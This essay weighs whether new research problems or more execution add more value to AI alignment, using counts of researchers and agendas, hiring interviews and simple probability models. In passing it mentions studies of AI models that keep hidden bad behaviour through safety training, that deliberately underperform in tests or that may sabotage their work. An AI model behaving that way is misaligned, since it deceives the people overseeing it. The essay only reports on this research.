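# Are research ideas cheap in AI alignment? How to judge whether a new problem formulation or more execution is worth more

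## The objection and what it assumes

AI alignment research studies how to build AI systems that do what people want and do not cause serious harm. Researchers describe this aim in different ways. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), for example, mentions preventing harm, following human intent and promoting human well-being. The work ranges from mathematical theory to experiments on commercial language models.

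Researchers who propose a new problem in AI alignment often hear that the field already has more open problems and research programmes than people, and that it would be more useful to work on one of those. Two common replies are that good problems are rare, however long the lists are, and that a precisely stated problem attracts researchers from other fields who would not otherwise have come. The answer matters to a researcher deciding whether to spend a year formulating a new problem or working on an old one, and to a funder deciding which of the two to support with one more grant.

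### Formulations, agendas and execution

A formulation defines a problem by specifying what researchers should find out or build. People in this dispute mostly use "ideas" to mean formulations. An agenda is a set of related problems, with an argument for why solving them would make AI safer. Execution is the research done on a stated problem, such as experiments, proofs, engineering, analysis and writing up.

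In *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez describes a project at the AI company Anthropic that had an agenda, a formulation and execution. The agenda was to build "model organisms", AI models that researchers deliberately give a particular fault to study it, much as biologists breed flies with a known defect. The formulation was the question of whether the usual safety training would remove a model's hidden bad behaviour. Execution meant making such models, putting them through the training and checking what was left. The hidden behaviour survived in some cases.

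Before the team settled on that question, Perez's colleague Evan Hubinger, an experienced researcher, spent about a week thinking about which faults would be worth demonstrating. A week seems short compared with the work of the experiments, so it is understandable that people conclude formulations generally take little effort. But the time Hubinger took is weak evidence of how many other people could have produced something as good in a week.

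### The saying behind the objection

The objection resembles an older Silicon Valley saying that ideas are cheap and execution is everything. Sivers (2005), in *Ideas are just a multiplier of execution*, scores ideas from −1 (awful) to 20 (brilliant), prices execution from $1 (none) to $10 million (brilliant), and multiplies the two to get the value of a business. A brilliant idea that nobody carries out is therefore worth $20. Mann (2008), in *Ideas, Execution, and the Rare Auteur*, called the post profound.

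Sivers's figures are only illustrations, but because his model multiplies the idea by the execution, better ideas are worth most to the people who execute best. Replacing a so-so idea (5) with a brilliant one (20) gains $15,000 under weak execution and $150 million under brilliant execution. In his model, then, good ideas should become more valuable to a field as its execution improves, which is at odds with the slogan.

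The venture capitalist John Doerr put the saying most bluntly at a San Francisco event: "Ideas are easy. Execution is everything" (Kerr 2015, *Doerr*). He used nearly the same words when accepting a lifetime achievement award. These investors were reacting to entrepreneurs who will not describe their plans until the listener signs a confidentiality agreement. O'Reilly's *Trust Me, Your Idea Is Worthless*, a chapter of a handbook for start-up founders, complains about this, and so does Sivers. Whether an investor should sign such an agreement is a narrow question, and a sensible answer to it does not show what a research field should produce.

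Malina, Guzey and Aschenbrenner, in *Ideas not mattering is a psyop*, argue that the saying that ideas are cheap is wrong even for start-ups. Suppose that Amazon had a 10% chance of success if it began with books and a 1% chance if it began with cat toys. Books would make success ten times more likely, but the company would still fail nine times out of ten, usually for reasons other than the idea, so someone studying the failures would conclude that ideas hardly matter. They also argue that good execution includes many smaller ideas. In the 1980s, for example, many economists wanted a theory in which growth comes from inside the economy, and Paul Romer won a Nobel prize for working out how to put research and development into a tractable model of it. This makes formulation and execution harder to separate, but a researcher planning a year's work still has to decide whether to start from someone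 else's problem.

The best-known retort comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever quoted the saying that ideas are cheap, granted that "there is truth to that", and then repeated a line he had seen on Twitter: "If ideas are so cheap, how come no one's having any ideas?" He was talking about AI companies in general and did not apply the line to alignment. He said that years of making models bigger had led everyone to do the same thing, until there were more companies than ideas. His complaint is as much that companies follow one another as that ideas are rare. They may all follow one idea because good alternatives are hard to think of, or because the one they have still works.

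Sutskever went on to say that research has several bottlenecks, including ideas and the means to carry them out, such as computing power and engineering. Computing power was the constraint in the 1990s, when people had good ideas but their computers were too small to show convincingly that the ideas worked. Computing power has since grown so much that testing an idea often takes only a modest amount of it. For example, the original experiments on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 of the graphics chips of 2017. The scarce input changes over time, and Sutskever's own emphasis has changed too. In 2023 he told Patel that coming up with wholly new ideas was "a modest part of the work" and that understanding existing results mattered more.

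### Plentiful ideas and the value of one more

A bakery has four bakers who can together shape 100 loaves an hour, and one oven that can bake 60. A fifth baker would add no bread, but a second oven would add 40 loaves an hour, bringing output up to the bakers' limit. Economists would call the oven the binding constraint. In a research field, the binding constraint is the input for which one more unit would raise useful output most. The marginal value of an input is what one more unit of it adds, given what is already there. The fifth baker's marginal value is therefore zero, even though the bakery would have nothing to sell without bakers.

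Now suppose the bakery has 500 recipes and uses twelve. An ordinary 501st is worth nothing. But if the 501st sells better than the weakest of the twelve, it is worth the difference every day the bakery opens, however many unused recipes there are. So even if research ideas are plentiful, it follows that one more is worth little only if the next one will be no better than those in use.

Dettmers (2017) similarly separates total importance from individual contribution. In his thought experiment, ideas, communication and implementation each deserve a third of the credit for a field's results, because none achieves anything without the others. If one person has all the ideas while 1,000 people communicate them and 1,000 implement them, the person with the ideas gets 1/3 of the credit and each implementer gets 1/3000. With 1,000 thinkers and one implementer, the implementer gets 1/3 and each thinker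 gets 1/3000. Perez recommends this framework for deciding whether to work on ideas or execution, and guesses that people disagree about how to choose projects partly because they disagree about which of the two alignment lacks.

Dettmers's way of assigning credit is a good first test, but it gives an average, and someone choosing what to do next needs to know how much one more contribution would add. It would give the oven half the credit for the bread and each of the four bakers an eighth, even though a fifth baker would add nothing.

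### Four premises

Stated as strongly as possible, the objection to new formulations rests on four premises:

1. Surplus: the field has many more open problems than people to work on them.
2. Readiness: enough of those problems are good, and ready for someone to start on.
3. Selection: researchers can find the good ones.
4. Fixed headcount: a new formulation does not change how many people work in the field.

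If all four hold, another formulation adds little, while another person to execute adds a lot. "Enough" means more good problems than researchers. "Good" has to mean about as good as the proposed new problem, for the same reason that the 501st recipe had to be ordinary.

Few people would dispute that AI alignment has a surplus of research ideas. The post *100+ concrete projects and open problems in evals* gathers suggestions from more than 20 experts in just one part of the field, testing AI models for dangerous abilities and tendencies. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for proposals from a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, describes 21 research areas. Individual researchers report the same surplus on a smaller scale. In *The Feeling of Idea Scarcity*, johnswentworth (2022) writes that newcomers cling to their first big idea because it is the only one they have, and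 advises them to find others. One commenter there has written down more ideas than anyone could investigate, but thinks it takes a few failures, perhaps a few dozen, to get the full benefit of working this way.

Readiness is more open to doubt. *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals*, the document behind the testing list, aims to offer "ready to go" ideas that a newcomer could carry out in days or weeks. But Perez says that people have long discussed many other areas of alignment without running experiments, perhaps because someone must first work out how to turn the idea into an experiment. This could mean that there is too little execution, or that the problems on the lists are not yet ready to execute. Perez's own case for execution depends on some current agendas being promising and getting too little work, and the advice is not meant for anyone who thinks otherwise.

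Open Philanthropy marks its favourite research areas with a star and those where it will set a high bar with a dagger, so at least one funder believes it can select among them. Experienced people do not always agree on how to choose, however. A critic replying to Perez called his way of choosing projects a recipe for mediocre ones with almost no counterfactual impact, since somebody else would probably have done something similar anyway. If the critic is right, people are crowding into a few obvious problems and leaving the rest of the list untouched, so another researcher adds less than one would expect from the surplus of ideas.

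People who make the objection seldom state the premise that headcount is fixed, perhaps because it seems obvious that writing down a problem does not produce a person to solve it.

### What happens when a premise fails

A small example shows that the conclusion needs all four premises. Suppose ten researchers each finish one problem a year. Solving a good problem counts as 1 and solving a bad one counts as 0. In the table, one premise is false at a time, and the new formulation is always good.

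| Situation | Output per year | Added by one more formulation | Added by one more researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four premises hold: 40 problems, all good | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| No surplus: 8 problems, all good | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Too few ready: 40 problems, 6 good | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| No selection: 40 problems, 10 good, researchers choose blindly | 2.5 | 0.75 if people can see that it is good, 0.18 if they cannot | 0.25 |
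| Headcount moves: 40 problems, all good, and the new one brings in one outsider | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The row on selection supports new formulations less than it may seem to. If researchers cannot tell good problems from bad, a new good problem helps a great deal only when its merit is obvious. Otherwise it just raises the share of good problems from 10 in 40 to 11 in 41, and an extra researcher is worth more. Someone who argues that good formulations are hard to recognise must therefore explain why people will recognise the next one.

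The zero in the first row depends on every good problem being equally valuable. If the new problem were worth 3, one researcher would switch to it and output would rise by 2, as much as from two new hires. The example also leaves out the work of writing a formulation, and including it could reverse some of these comparisons.

If good formulations are rare, then most of the listed problems are padding or the good ones are hard to pick out. Either would undermine the objection's assumptions about readiness and selection. If the claim about outside researchers is true, the assumption of fixed headcount would be wrong. Both claims are compatible with a surplus of open problems, so counting those problems, as the objection usually does first, cannot settle the matter.

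The two replies are in some tension. Someone who relies on rarity is saying that the field lacks problems worth working on, while someone who relies on outside researchers can accept that the field lacks people and offer the new formulation as a way to recruit them. Both claims could be true of different parts of alignment, but they call for different evidence and would justify different grants. The first would justify a grant for a problem better than the ones people now work on, and the second a grant for a problem that outside researchers will take up.

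A funder who sides with the objection may also have trouble finding supervisors for new researchers. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship programme for new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Technical employers mostly wanted people who can quickly carry out experiments on established agendas, as we would expect if the objection is right. Yet MATS Research thinks that training people to set new agendas may be worth more to the field, and the shortage it stresses most is of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each of them can mentor only a few juniors before the quality suffers. The extra researcher in the table works unaided from the first day, but many of the people a grant could add to the field would need supervision.

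## Measuring what the field is short of

One way to test the claim that AI alignment has more open problems than people is to count both. Another is to ask employers and funders, who see which projects lack staff and which applicants don't get a job or a grant. Both kinds of evidence somewhat support the objection, but less than a quick reading suggests.

### Agendas and headcount

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers the year to the end of November 2025 and sorts about 800 links to papers and posts into about 70 agendas. For most agendas, Arb Research also estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) working on them. Two people who each spend half their working time on an agenda count as one FTE.

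| Agenda | What people working on it do | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Train commercial models towards better behaviour, mostly inside the companies that make them | More than 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a neural network | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Break a model's internal activity into separate features that people can interpret | 50–100 |
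| Emergent misalignment | Study why training a model on one narrow bad task can make it misbehave generally | 10–50 |
| Natural abstractions | Build a theory of concepts and of how to translate between different minds' concepts | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents and of what it means for two of them to be aligned | 3 |

Researchers cluster in a few agendas. Of the 64 entries with an estimate, five have at least 100 FTEs and 18 have ten or fewer. The eight theoretical agendas with an estimate have between 14 and 73 FTEs in total, fewer than reverse engineering alone.

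Headcount does not show whether an agenda is promising or neglected. Arb Research lists 44 papers and posts on sparse coding from that one year, but it also lists a critical report from Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team got negative results and gave the approach lower priority. An agenda may have few researchers because few people have the mathematics for it, or because most researchers have looked at it and doubt that it will work.

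These estimates are rough. Arb Research's reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and were not specialists in most of the topics. Some ranges span a factor of ten. For example, the estimate for AI control, which aims to get useful work out of models that may be trying to sabotage that work, is 5 to 50 FTEs. A reader from the company AE Studio found that the entry on its work gave three paper titles that did not exist, although the links led to real papers. Still, the gap between 3 people and more than 500 is too wide for such errors to explain.

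McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the field's size by organisation instead of by agenda. McAleese listed every technical AI safety organisation that came up in a search, looked at its team page, LinkedIn staff and publications, and made what McAleese calls an intuitive guess at its FTEs. The total for 2025 is 604 FTEs at 67 active organisations. McAleese's estimate for 2022 was about 300.

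Some of the apparent doubling is probably due to the 2025 count including organisations that the earlier one left out. McAleese's newer data fit growth of about 21% a year, which would put the 2022 figure nearer 340. If growth continued at that rate, the field would have had about 730 technical FTEs by autumn 2026.

All of these figures are probably too low. One reader noted that McAleese always revised past years upward, as if each new count found people who had already been working on safety for years. The reader suggested that, if that pattern holds, the current figure is 50–100% too low, which would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 FTEs in 2025. Another reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, where McAleese has 30. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought that dozens of organisations were missing, and McAleese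 agreed to add the ones the commenter named.

The low ends of the estimates in Arb Research's review add up to about 1,640 FTEs, more than two and a half times McAleese's total. Some of the difference is double counting. For example, the entries for "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" list the same ten researchers and the same estimate of 30 to 60. The rest is largely because the two counts define safety researchers differently. Arb Research includes the company teams that train commercial models to behave well, which is why its estimate for iterative alignment reaches 500. McAleese counts only teams that work full time on safety or interpretability, which gives 90 FTEs for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined.

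### Problems per researcher

Several published lists of open problems are long enough to suggest a large surplus. Neel Nanda's list for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside neural networks, has 200 problems. In 2024, Anwar and colleagues posed more than 200 research questions about the safety of language models. The list of projects on testing AI models, mentioned earlier, has more than 100. New lists keep appearing. Arb Research's review covers lists of open problems in interpretability (by Sharkey and colleagues), making models forget dangerous knowledge, managing the risks of openly released models, and emergent misalignment.

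The three lists with a known length have at least 500 problems in total, fewer than one for each of the 600 researchers in McAleese's count. The ratio is a little higher within single subfields. McAleese's interpretability organisations have 122 FTEs, or about 1.6 of Nanda's problems per person. Organisations that specialise in testing have 100 FTEs, enough for each person to take one project from the testing list, and many of those projects should take only days or weeks. If the average problem took one researcher three months, 600 people would finish all 500 in about eleven weeks.

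This makes the length of the lists poor evidence of a surplus, but it does not show that the field is about to run out of problems. A list includes only some of the problems its compilers could think of, solving one problem usually raises others, and researchers have plenty of ideas that they never publish.

The ratio also depends on what counts as a problem, as the next table shows. The last column uses the upper end of the correction that McAleese's reader suggested.

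| What one counts | Number | People per item, if the field has 600 | People per item, if it has 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research areas in Open Philanthropy's call for proposals | 21 | 29 | 57 |
| Agendas in Arb Research's review | About 70 | 9 | 17 |
| Problems on the three lists | At least 500 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The top row doesn't show that the field is short of ideas, because it counts research areas, and one area can contain many problems. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July, also lists broad areas. Its headings include "System Evaluations" and "Loss-of-control risk assessment", and either could occupy dozens of people for years. Splitting such areas into separate problems would raise the number of problems per researcher, perhaps by a lot.

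Agendas are not a natural unit either. The *Methodology* of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety says an agenda may be work with similar methods, work with similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". In 2025 the reviewers split some agendas and merged others, and they expect to change the categories again. Another team could probably have sorted the same papers into 40 agendas or 150.

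Other corrections lower the ratio. The same work is often listed in several places. Arb Research, for example, files one update from the UK's AI Security Institute, on models that deliberately underperform in tests, under three agendas. Lists of problems presumably overlap too, so 500 entries would be fewer than 500 separate problems. McAleese's count also leaves out some people, such as staff at AI companies who work on safety some of the time, and academics who do similar research but call it something else. Arb Research found, for example, that some academics write about "steerability" when others would say "alignment".

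Splitting broad topics probably matters more than the other corrections, because a single topic can contain a hundred problems, while researchers are undercounted by perhaps a factor of two. So the field probably has more problems than people, as the objection assumes, though nobody can reliably estimate the ratio.

### Whether researchers take up listed problems

A surplus can persist because researchers are working through the lists as fast as they can, or because they are ignoring them. Adding researchers would help in the first case but perhaps not in the second.

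There is some evidence about one short list. In August 2023 the researcher known as davidad published a list of core AI safety problems. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) matches the agendas of 2025 to 13 problems based on that list. Three of them account for 79 of the 128 matches:

- goals that an AI learned in training may not carry over properly to new situations (29 agendas)
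- a superintelligent AI could fool the people supervising it (26)
- human values are hard to specify (24).

At the other extreme, only one agenda addresses the worry that preventing an AI catastrophe may require dangerous AI capabilities, and none addresses the worry that it may require plans too complex for people to understand.

These matches show which problems the agendas might help with, not whether davidad's list led anyone to work on them. The reviewers were guessing which problems an agenda would help with if it succeeded, and many researchers were working on the popular problems before davidad wrote them down. The neglected problems are still informative, because they had been on a well-known list for more than two years, while the field grew by around 20% a year, and almost nobody had built an agenda around them. Perhaps nobody knows how to start on them, in which case the obstacle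 is more that the problems aren't ready to be worked on than that the field lacks staff.

Emergent misalignment, by contrast, attracted researchers quickly. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a language model on one narrow bad task could make it misbehave in unrelated ways. By the end of November, Arb Research had listed 17 papers and posts on the subject and estimated that 10 to 50 people were working on it. Those people could have picked a problem from the existing lists but evidently preferred this one. The agenda began with a surprising experimental result, so it is not a clean example of the effect of a formulation alone. But it does suggest that researchers will leave old problems for a new one that looks better, and the objection holds only if they won't.

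Even the head of an AI company may have little say over what researchers work on. Arb Research quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "they're going to work on what they're going to work on".

### What employers and funders wanted in 2024

Interviews avoid some of the trouble with counting, because an employer knows which work is waiting for staff. yams, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, reported on 31 interviews that MATS held in the winter and spring of that year with researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and others. They divided researchers into three types:

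- Connectors develop new ideas that link theory with experiments, and choose what to work on from their own picture of the whole problem.
- Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to decide on the next.
- Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute most by managing people and projects and by communicating.

Their examples include Hubinger as a Connector and Perez as an Iterator, which fits how the work was divided in the Anthropic project on hidden bad behaviour. The types are loose, and yams and colleagues say experienced researchers often fit more than one.

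In these terms, the objection is that the field needs Iterators more than Connectors, and in 2024 most employers agreed. Safety teams at the large AI companies most wanted experienced Iterators, and organisations with fewer than ten people also put Iterators first. Those with ten to thirty people put Amplifiers first and Iterators second. Few organisations showed much interest in hiring Connectors, although most would have made an exception for someone with a strong record of influential ideas. Academics valued Connectors more than other employers did, but they too mainly wanted Iterators.

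When asked whether the organisation could use another person with big ideas, one interviewee replied that "the ideas would have to be really good", because many of the people offering ideas did not have good ones. Many aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes at the time, and yams and colleagues concluded that the field might be attracting too many inexperienced Connectors.

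The best evidence in these interviews for a surplus of ideas comes from the AI companies, whose safety teams had a large backlog of experiments they wanted to run. This backlog is more convincing than a published list of ideas because the teams had already decided the work was worth doing and only lacked the people to do it.

But the backlog also contained questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Deciding what experiment would answer a question is a small piece of formulation. This is presumably one reason the companies asked for experienced Iterators, who can design and run a series of experiments. So part of what employers describe as a shortage of execution is a shortage of people who can make a vague question specific. That is a much more modest kind of formulation than inventing an agenda, though, so not all of this demand counts as demand for new agendas.

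Funders of independent researchers most clearly supported the objection. They told MATS that they had plenty of talented applicants but would have preferred more proposals on a few promising existing directions, such as those in Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals, and fewer speculative new agendas.

### What changed by late 2025

In MATS's interviews in late 2025, technical employers still preferred Iterators. But most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, because they thought AI would do more of the day-to-day experimental work.

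It is hard to know how much to trust this forecast. When a reader asked whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 report held up, John Teichman, who wrote its successor, replied that MATS had not done so formally. Teichman's impression was that the three types were still useful, but that the AI companies had begun to look for a mixture of Connector and Iterator, or at least for Iterators with "extreme research taste". Research taste is the ability to tell in advance which problems and approaches are worth working on. In 2024, interviewees had not consistently agreed about future needs, so the agreement in the later report is at least new.

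Neither set of interviews is a statistical survey. MATS chose whom to interview, summarised its impressions and mostly did not say how many people held each view. Its staff also train researchers, so they may be quick to see problems that training would solve.

The preference for Iterators is also hard to reconcile with how employers hired in 2025. They had too few senior staff to train anyone, so they tended to hire only people who could work with minimal supervision, typically experienced researchers who could set their own research agendas. An employer who wants an Iterator but will only hire someone who can run a research programme wants both of the abilities that the objection treats as separate.

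### Why employers' demand can differ from value to the field

New agendas could be valuable even if few organisations want to hire Connectors, because an employer cares about its own programme, whereas a new agenda may mostly benefit other people.

The problem is clearest at small organisations. According to yams and colleagues, most of them exist to pursue the vision of a single Connector, who founded the organisation to hire people to help. A second Connector with a different vision would be a distraction, however good that vision was. About two thirds of the active organisations in McAleese's table (43) are small, with fewer than ten FTEs.

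Suppose a small organisation can hire one more person. An Iterator would add 1 unit of useful work to the founder's agenda. A Connector has a 10% chance of producing an agenda worth 30 units to the field, of which the organisation would get 2. The Connector's expected value is 3 to the field but 0.2 to the organisation, so the organisation hires the Iterator. If the Connector's chance were 1%, the expected value to the field would fall to 0.3, and the Iterator would be the better hire for the field too. The organisation makes the same choice in both cases, so we can't tell from its choice which situation the field is in.

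Large organisations are less dependent on one person's vision, but they also have their own reasons for hiring as they do. Several interviewees at growing organisations told yams and colleagues that people with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise. These organisations needed managers and their existing leaders could supply the vision, so they favoured applicants who would cooperate. That preference makes sense for a team that has already decided what to do, but it has little bearing on whether the team chose well.

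Demand for new agendas probably shows up more in the founding of organisations than in hiring, since companies rarely advertise for someone to start a rival. In McAleese's table, 243 of the field's 604 FTEs (40%) work at organisations that began in 2023 or later. Teichman's impression is that most organisations start with one Connector who has a new agenda, and everyone else there iterates. If so, much of the recent demand for Iterators exists because Connectors had ideas and raised money for them.

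That figure overstates what new agendas contributed. The UK government set up the largest of the new organisations, the AI Security Institute, which has 50 FTEs. Some of the others pursue ideas that were already common, and many of their staff would have found safety work elsewhere. Still, so many of the jobs are at new organisations that job advertisements seem an incomplete measure of the demand for ideas. MATS reports that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded an organisation.

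Funders are better placed than employers to judge what the field needs, because they do not have to fit a new agenda into an existing team, so their preference for existing directions deserves more weight. But they were comparing their favourite directions with the speculative agendas that independent researchers actually sent them, and the average unsolicited agenda was probably not as good. A researcher without a track record therefore has good reason to expect a sceptical reception, but a funder cannot use this comparison to decide what to do with an unusually good proposal. Most employers in the same study would have made room for an exceptional Connector, even though they had little interest in Connectors generally. The comparison is also partly circular, because the existing directions include the ones that a funder had chosen for its own call for proposals.

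It is hard to tell which Connectors are exceptional. Yams and colleagues say that Connectors' impact varies widely, with inexperienced ones tending to contribute little while experienced ones can change the direction of the whole field. Most interviewees thought that the reliable way to identify a good Connector was for several experts to talk with the person over several weeks. An employer can avoid this long process by hiring an Iterator, whose ability can be judged fairly well from published papers and speed in a programming test. Some of the low demand for Connectors may therefore reflect the difficulty of finding good ones rather than a belief that good ones add little.

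### Whether supervision is scarcer than either

In late 2025, MATS stressed the shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others more than any shortage of ideas or of people to carry them out. Many talented junior researchers were trying to enter the field, but organisations with money to hire often could not take them on.

If this is right, both sides of the original dispute are wrong about which input the field is short of. Suppose the field has ten supervisors who can each guide three juniors, and 50 juniors want to join. Only 30 get a place. A 51st junior would add nothing, while an eleventh supervisor would add their own research and the work of three more juniors. An extra problem of average quality would also add nothing, because the 30 juniors already have enough to do.

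The evidence for a supervision shortage is reasonably good but not conclusive. A shortage fits the 2024 interviews, in which organisations of ten to thirty people already wanted Amplifiers most, though they were then mainly asking for management skills and did not insist on senior researchers. It also explains why employers rely so heavily on references from trusted colleagues, since a hiring mistake uses up supervision they cannot replace. However, MATS is a mentorship programme, so it has an interest in concluding that mentors are scarce. The shortage is not universal either, as some larger organisations had senior staff with time to supervise but could not hire because of internal headcount limits.

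Several of MATS's recommendations are meant to make existing supervision go further. Mentors could write standardised evaluations of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence, so that the next employer does not have to assess these from scratch. Organisations could also run four-week work trials purely to assess candidates. This would let them screen four to five times as many people, though they would get less research from each. Each MATS fellow has a research manager as well as a mentor. In its first four years, the programme took 446 fellows with just over 100 mentors, or about four fellows per mentor over the whole period.

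Supervision overlaps with formulation, however. MATS describes research taste as perhaps the most essential skill that technical applicants lack, by which it means identifying promising directions, scoping projects sensibly and setting priorities without constant guidance. Someone who can do these things can formulate problems. Much of the help that supervisors give juniors is telling them which question to work on and when to stop, which takes the same skill. So a shortage of supervisors may partly be a shortage of people who can formulate problems well.

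When a field is short of supervisors, the worth of a new formulation depends partly on how clearly it is stated. A supervisor can only help a few people at a time, but any number of juniors can read the same written problem. If it is clear enough for them to start work and check their own progress, the supervisor spends less time explaining and correcting. A senior person has to work out what a vague problem means before a junior can begin, so adding one could leave the field slightly worse off.

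When supervisors are scarce, work on a new formulation can also take supervision away from junior researchers, because the people best able to produce a good formulation are often the same people who could be supervising. If a senior researcher who would otherwise guide three juniors spends the year on a new agenda, the field loses the juniors' work as well as the researcher's own experiments, unless someone else can supervise the juniors. The field loses much less when a junior researcher works on a new agenda, because nobody is waiting for that person's supervision, but a junior researcher is probably also less likely to produce something that experienced researchers will want to use.

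## Calculating what one more formulation is worth

The counts suggest that alignment has more problems than people. A small model can show how large that surplus must be for the objection to hold, which the counts do not show. The model is only an illustration, with invented numbers and some unrealistic assumptions, but it helps show which facts about the field matter most.

### A field with N formulations and K teams

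Suppose a field has N formulations and K teams, where N is larger than K. Each team spends a year on a different formulation. A formulation's value is what the field gains if a team works on it, and one that nobody works on adds nothing. The values are independent. Everyone can see them, so the teams take the K best.

The answer depends on how much the values vary. Suppose first that they follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. About 37% of formulations are worth more than the average, 5% more than three times the average, and fewer than 1% more than five times the average. Statisticians call such a distribution thin-tailed, because very large values are so rare that they contribute little to the total.

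The formulas for this case use harmonic numbers. The nth harmonic number, H(n), is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, so H(3) is about 1.83. The best of N formulations has an expected value of H(N), the second best H(N) − 1, the third best H(N) − 1 − 1/2, and so on. With three formulations, the expected values are 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. Adding up the K best gives the field's expected total:

K × (1 + H(N) − H(K))

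One more team would take the best formulation that nobody is using, so it adds H(N) − H(K).

One more formulation helps only if it is among the K best of the N + 1 that now exist. It is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance of this is K/(N + 1). If it ranks that high, a team switches to it from the weakest formulation in use. In an exponential distribution, values above a threshold exceed it by 1 on average, however high the threshold is. One more formulation therefore adds K/(N + 1) on average.

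| Formulations | Teams | Expected total | Added by one more formulation | Added by one more team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 118.9 | 0.25 | 1.38 |
| 88 | 50 | 78.1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 60 | 50 | 59.0 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

With 200 formulations, another team adds more than five times as much as another formulation, so the objection holds. It fails with 60 formulations, because another formulation then adds more than four times as much as another team, even though ten formulations are still unused. Another team and another formulation add the same amount when there are about 1.76 formulations per team, and this ratio is nearly the same for any large number of teams.

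The threshold is for problems per team, not per person. If everyone in the field worked in teams of three, the three published lists would contain about 2.5 problems per team. That favors the objection, but it is too close to the threshold for such rough counts to be decisive.

### What a formulation costs

The comparison so far has been between one formulation and one team, but they require different amounts of researchers' time. In the field with 200 formulations, a team adds about 5.5 times as much in a year as an average formulation, so writing a formulation adds more than execution if it takes less than about nine weeks of a team's time. For example, a researcher working alone as the 51st team would add 1.38 in a year. The same researcher would add 1.47 if they could write six average formulations in that year instead.

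The break-even number of formulations per team rises as formulations get cheaper to write. If writing one costs a tenth as much as running a team for a year, writing a formulation and running a team are equally good value at 5.7 formulations per team. If writing one takes a week of a team's time, the break-even point is about 18 per team.

So if ideas take little time to produce, that is a reason to produce more of them, at least until there are so many that another adds almost nothing. The objection holds only if formulations are worth little compared with the time they take. Hubinger's week of thinking at Anthropic, for example, is evidence only about the time.

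### When a few formulations are worth far more than the rest

An exponential distribution may badly understate how good the best formulations are. The usual model for rare, very large values is a Pareto distribution, in which the share of formulations worth more than x is x^(−a), for any x above a minimum of 1. The exponent a must be greater than 1, or the average would be infinite. The closer a is to 1, the heavier the tail, which means a few formulations account for more of the total value.

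When N and K are large, one more team adds about (N/K)^(1/a), the value of the weakest formulation in use. A new formulation has about a K/N chance of exceeding that value, and when it does, the excess averages 1/(a − 1) times that value. So a new formulation and a new team add equal value on average when there are 1/(a − 1) formulations per team.

| Distribution of values | Share of total value in the best 1% | Break-even formulations per team | Worth of one more formulation, in teams (N = 200, K = 50) |
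|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6% | 1.76 | 0.18 |
| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 22% | 2 | 0.50 |
| Pareto, a = 1.1 | 66% | 10 | 2.5 |

With the heaviest tail in the table, the objection fails even with four formulations for every team. Most new formulations still go unused, but the few that teams take up can be much better than what they replace. In the exponential case, a new formulation that clears the bar beats it by 1 on average. With a = 1.1, it beats the bar by ten times the bar's value on average, and the bar is roughly what another team would have added. So even if only one new formulation in ten gets used, the average gain per new formulation is about the same as from adding another team.

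*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) derives the same contrast for the best of many ideas. The best value grows with the logarithm of the number of ideas if values are exponentially distributed, and as a power of that number if they follow a Pareto distribution. Doubling a long list would raise the best value by about 0.7 in the exponential case, but would nearly double it in the Pareto case with a = 1.1.

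A heavy tail does not always favour new formulations, though. The break-even point is higher than in the exponential case only if a is below about 1.57. With a = 2, it is lower, at one formulation per team. Even the worst formulation in a Pareto distribution with that exponent is worth half the average, so another team always has something worthwhile to do.

The average can also mislead someone who will write only one formulation. With a = 1.1, 200 formulations and 50 teams, three quarters of new formulations add nothing, and only about 12% add more than another team would. The average is worth 2.5 teams because a very small number of formulations are worth hundreds of teams. A funder who pays for 20 formulations has a better than 90% chance that at least one adds more than another team would, but a researcher who spends a year on one will probably add less than by working on execution, even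 though the formulation has the higher expected value.

Jones takes the growth in publications and patents as evidence that good inventions have a thin tail in technology generally. With a heavy tail, each new record would be much better than the last, and a constant number of records a year would keep the economy growing at a steady rate. With a thin tail, each record is only slightly better, so steady growth needs more of them every year. Annual academic publications have grown five- to ninefold since 1970, and patents have also risen sharply, though Jones grants that a patent may not mean what it used to. Alignment formulations could easily be different, and there is more direct evidence on how rare good ones are.

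### Relaxing the assumptions

Economists and management researchers have studied a similar problem in companies that need one very good product idea. *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) says that the quality of the best idea a group identifies depends on how many ideas it has, their average quality, how much that quality varies, and how well the group can tell which ideas are good. The calculations so far change only the number of ideas and how much they vary. Changing each of the other assumptions on its own matters at least as much.

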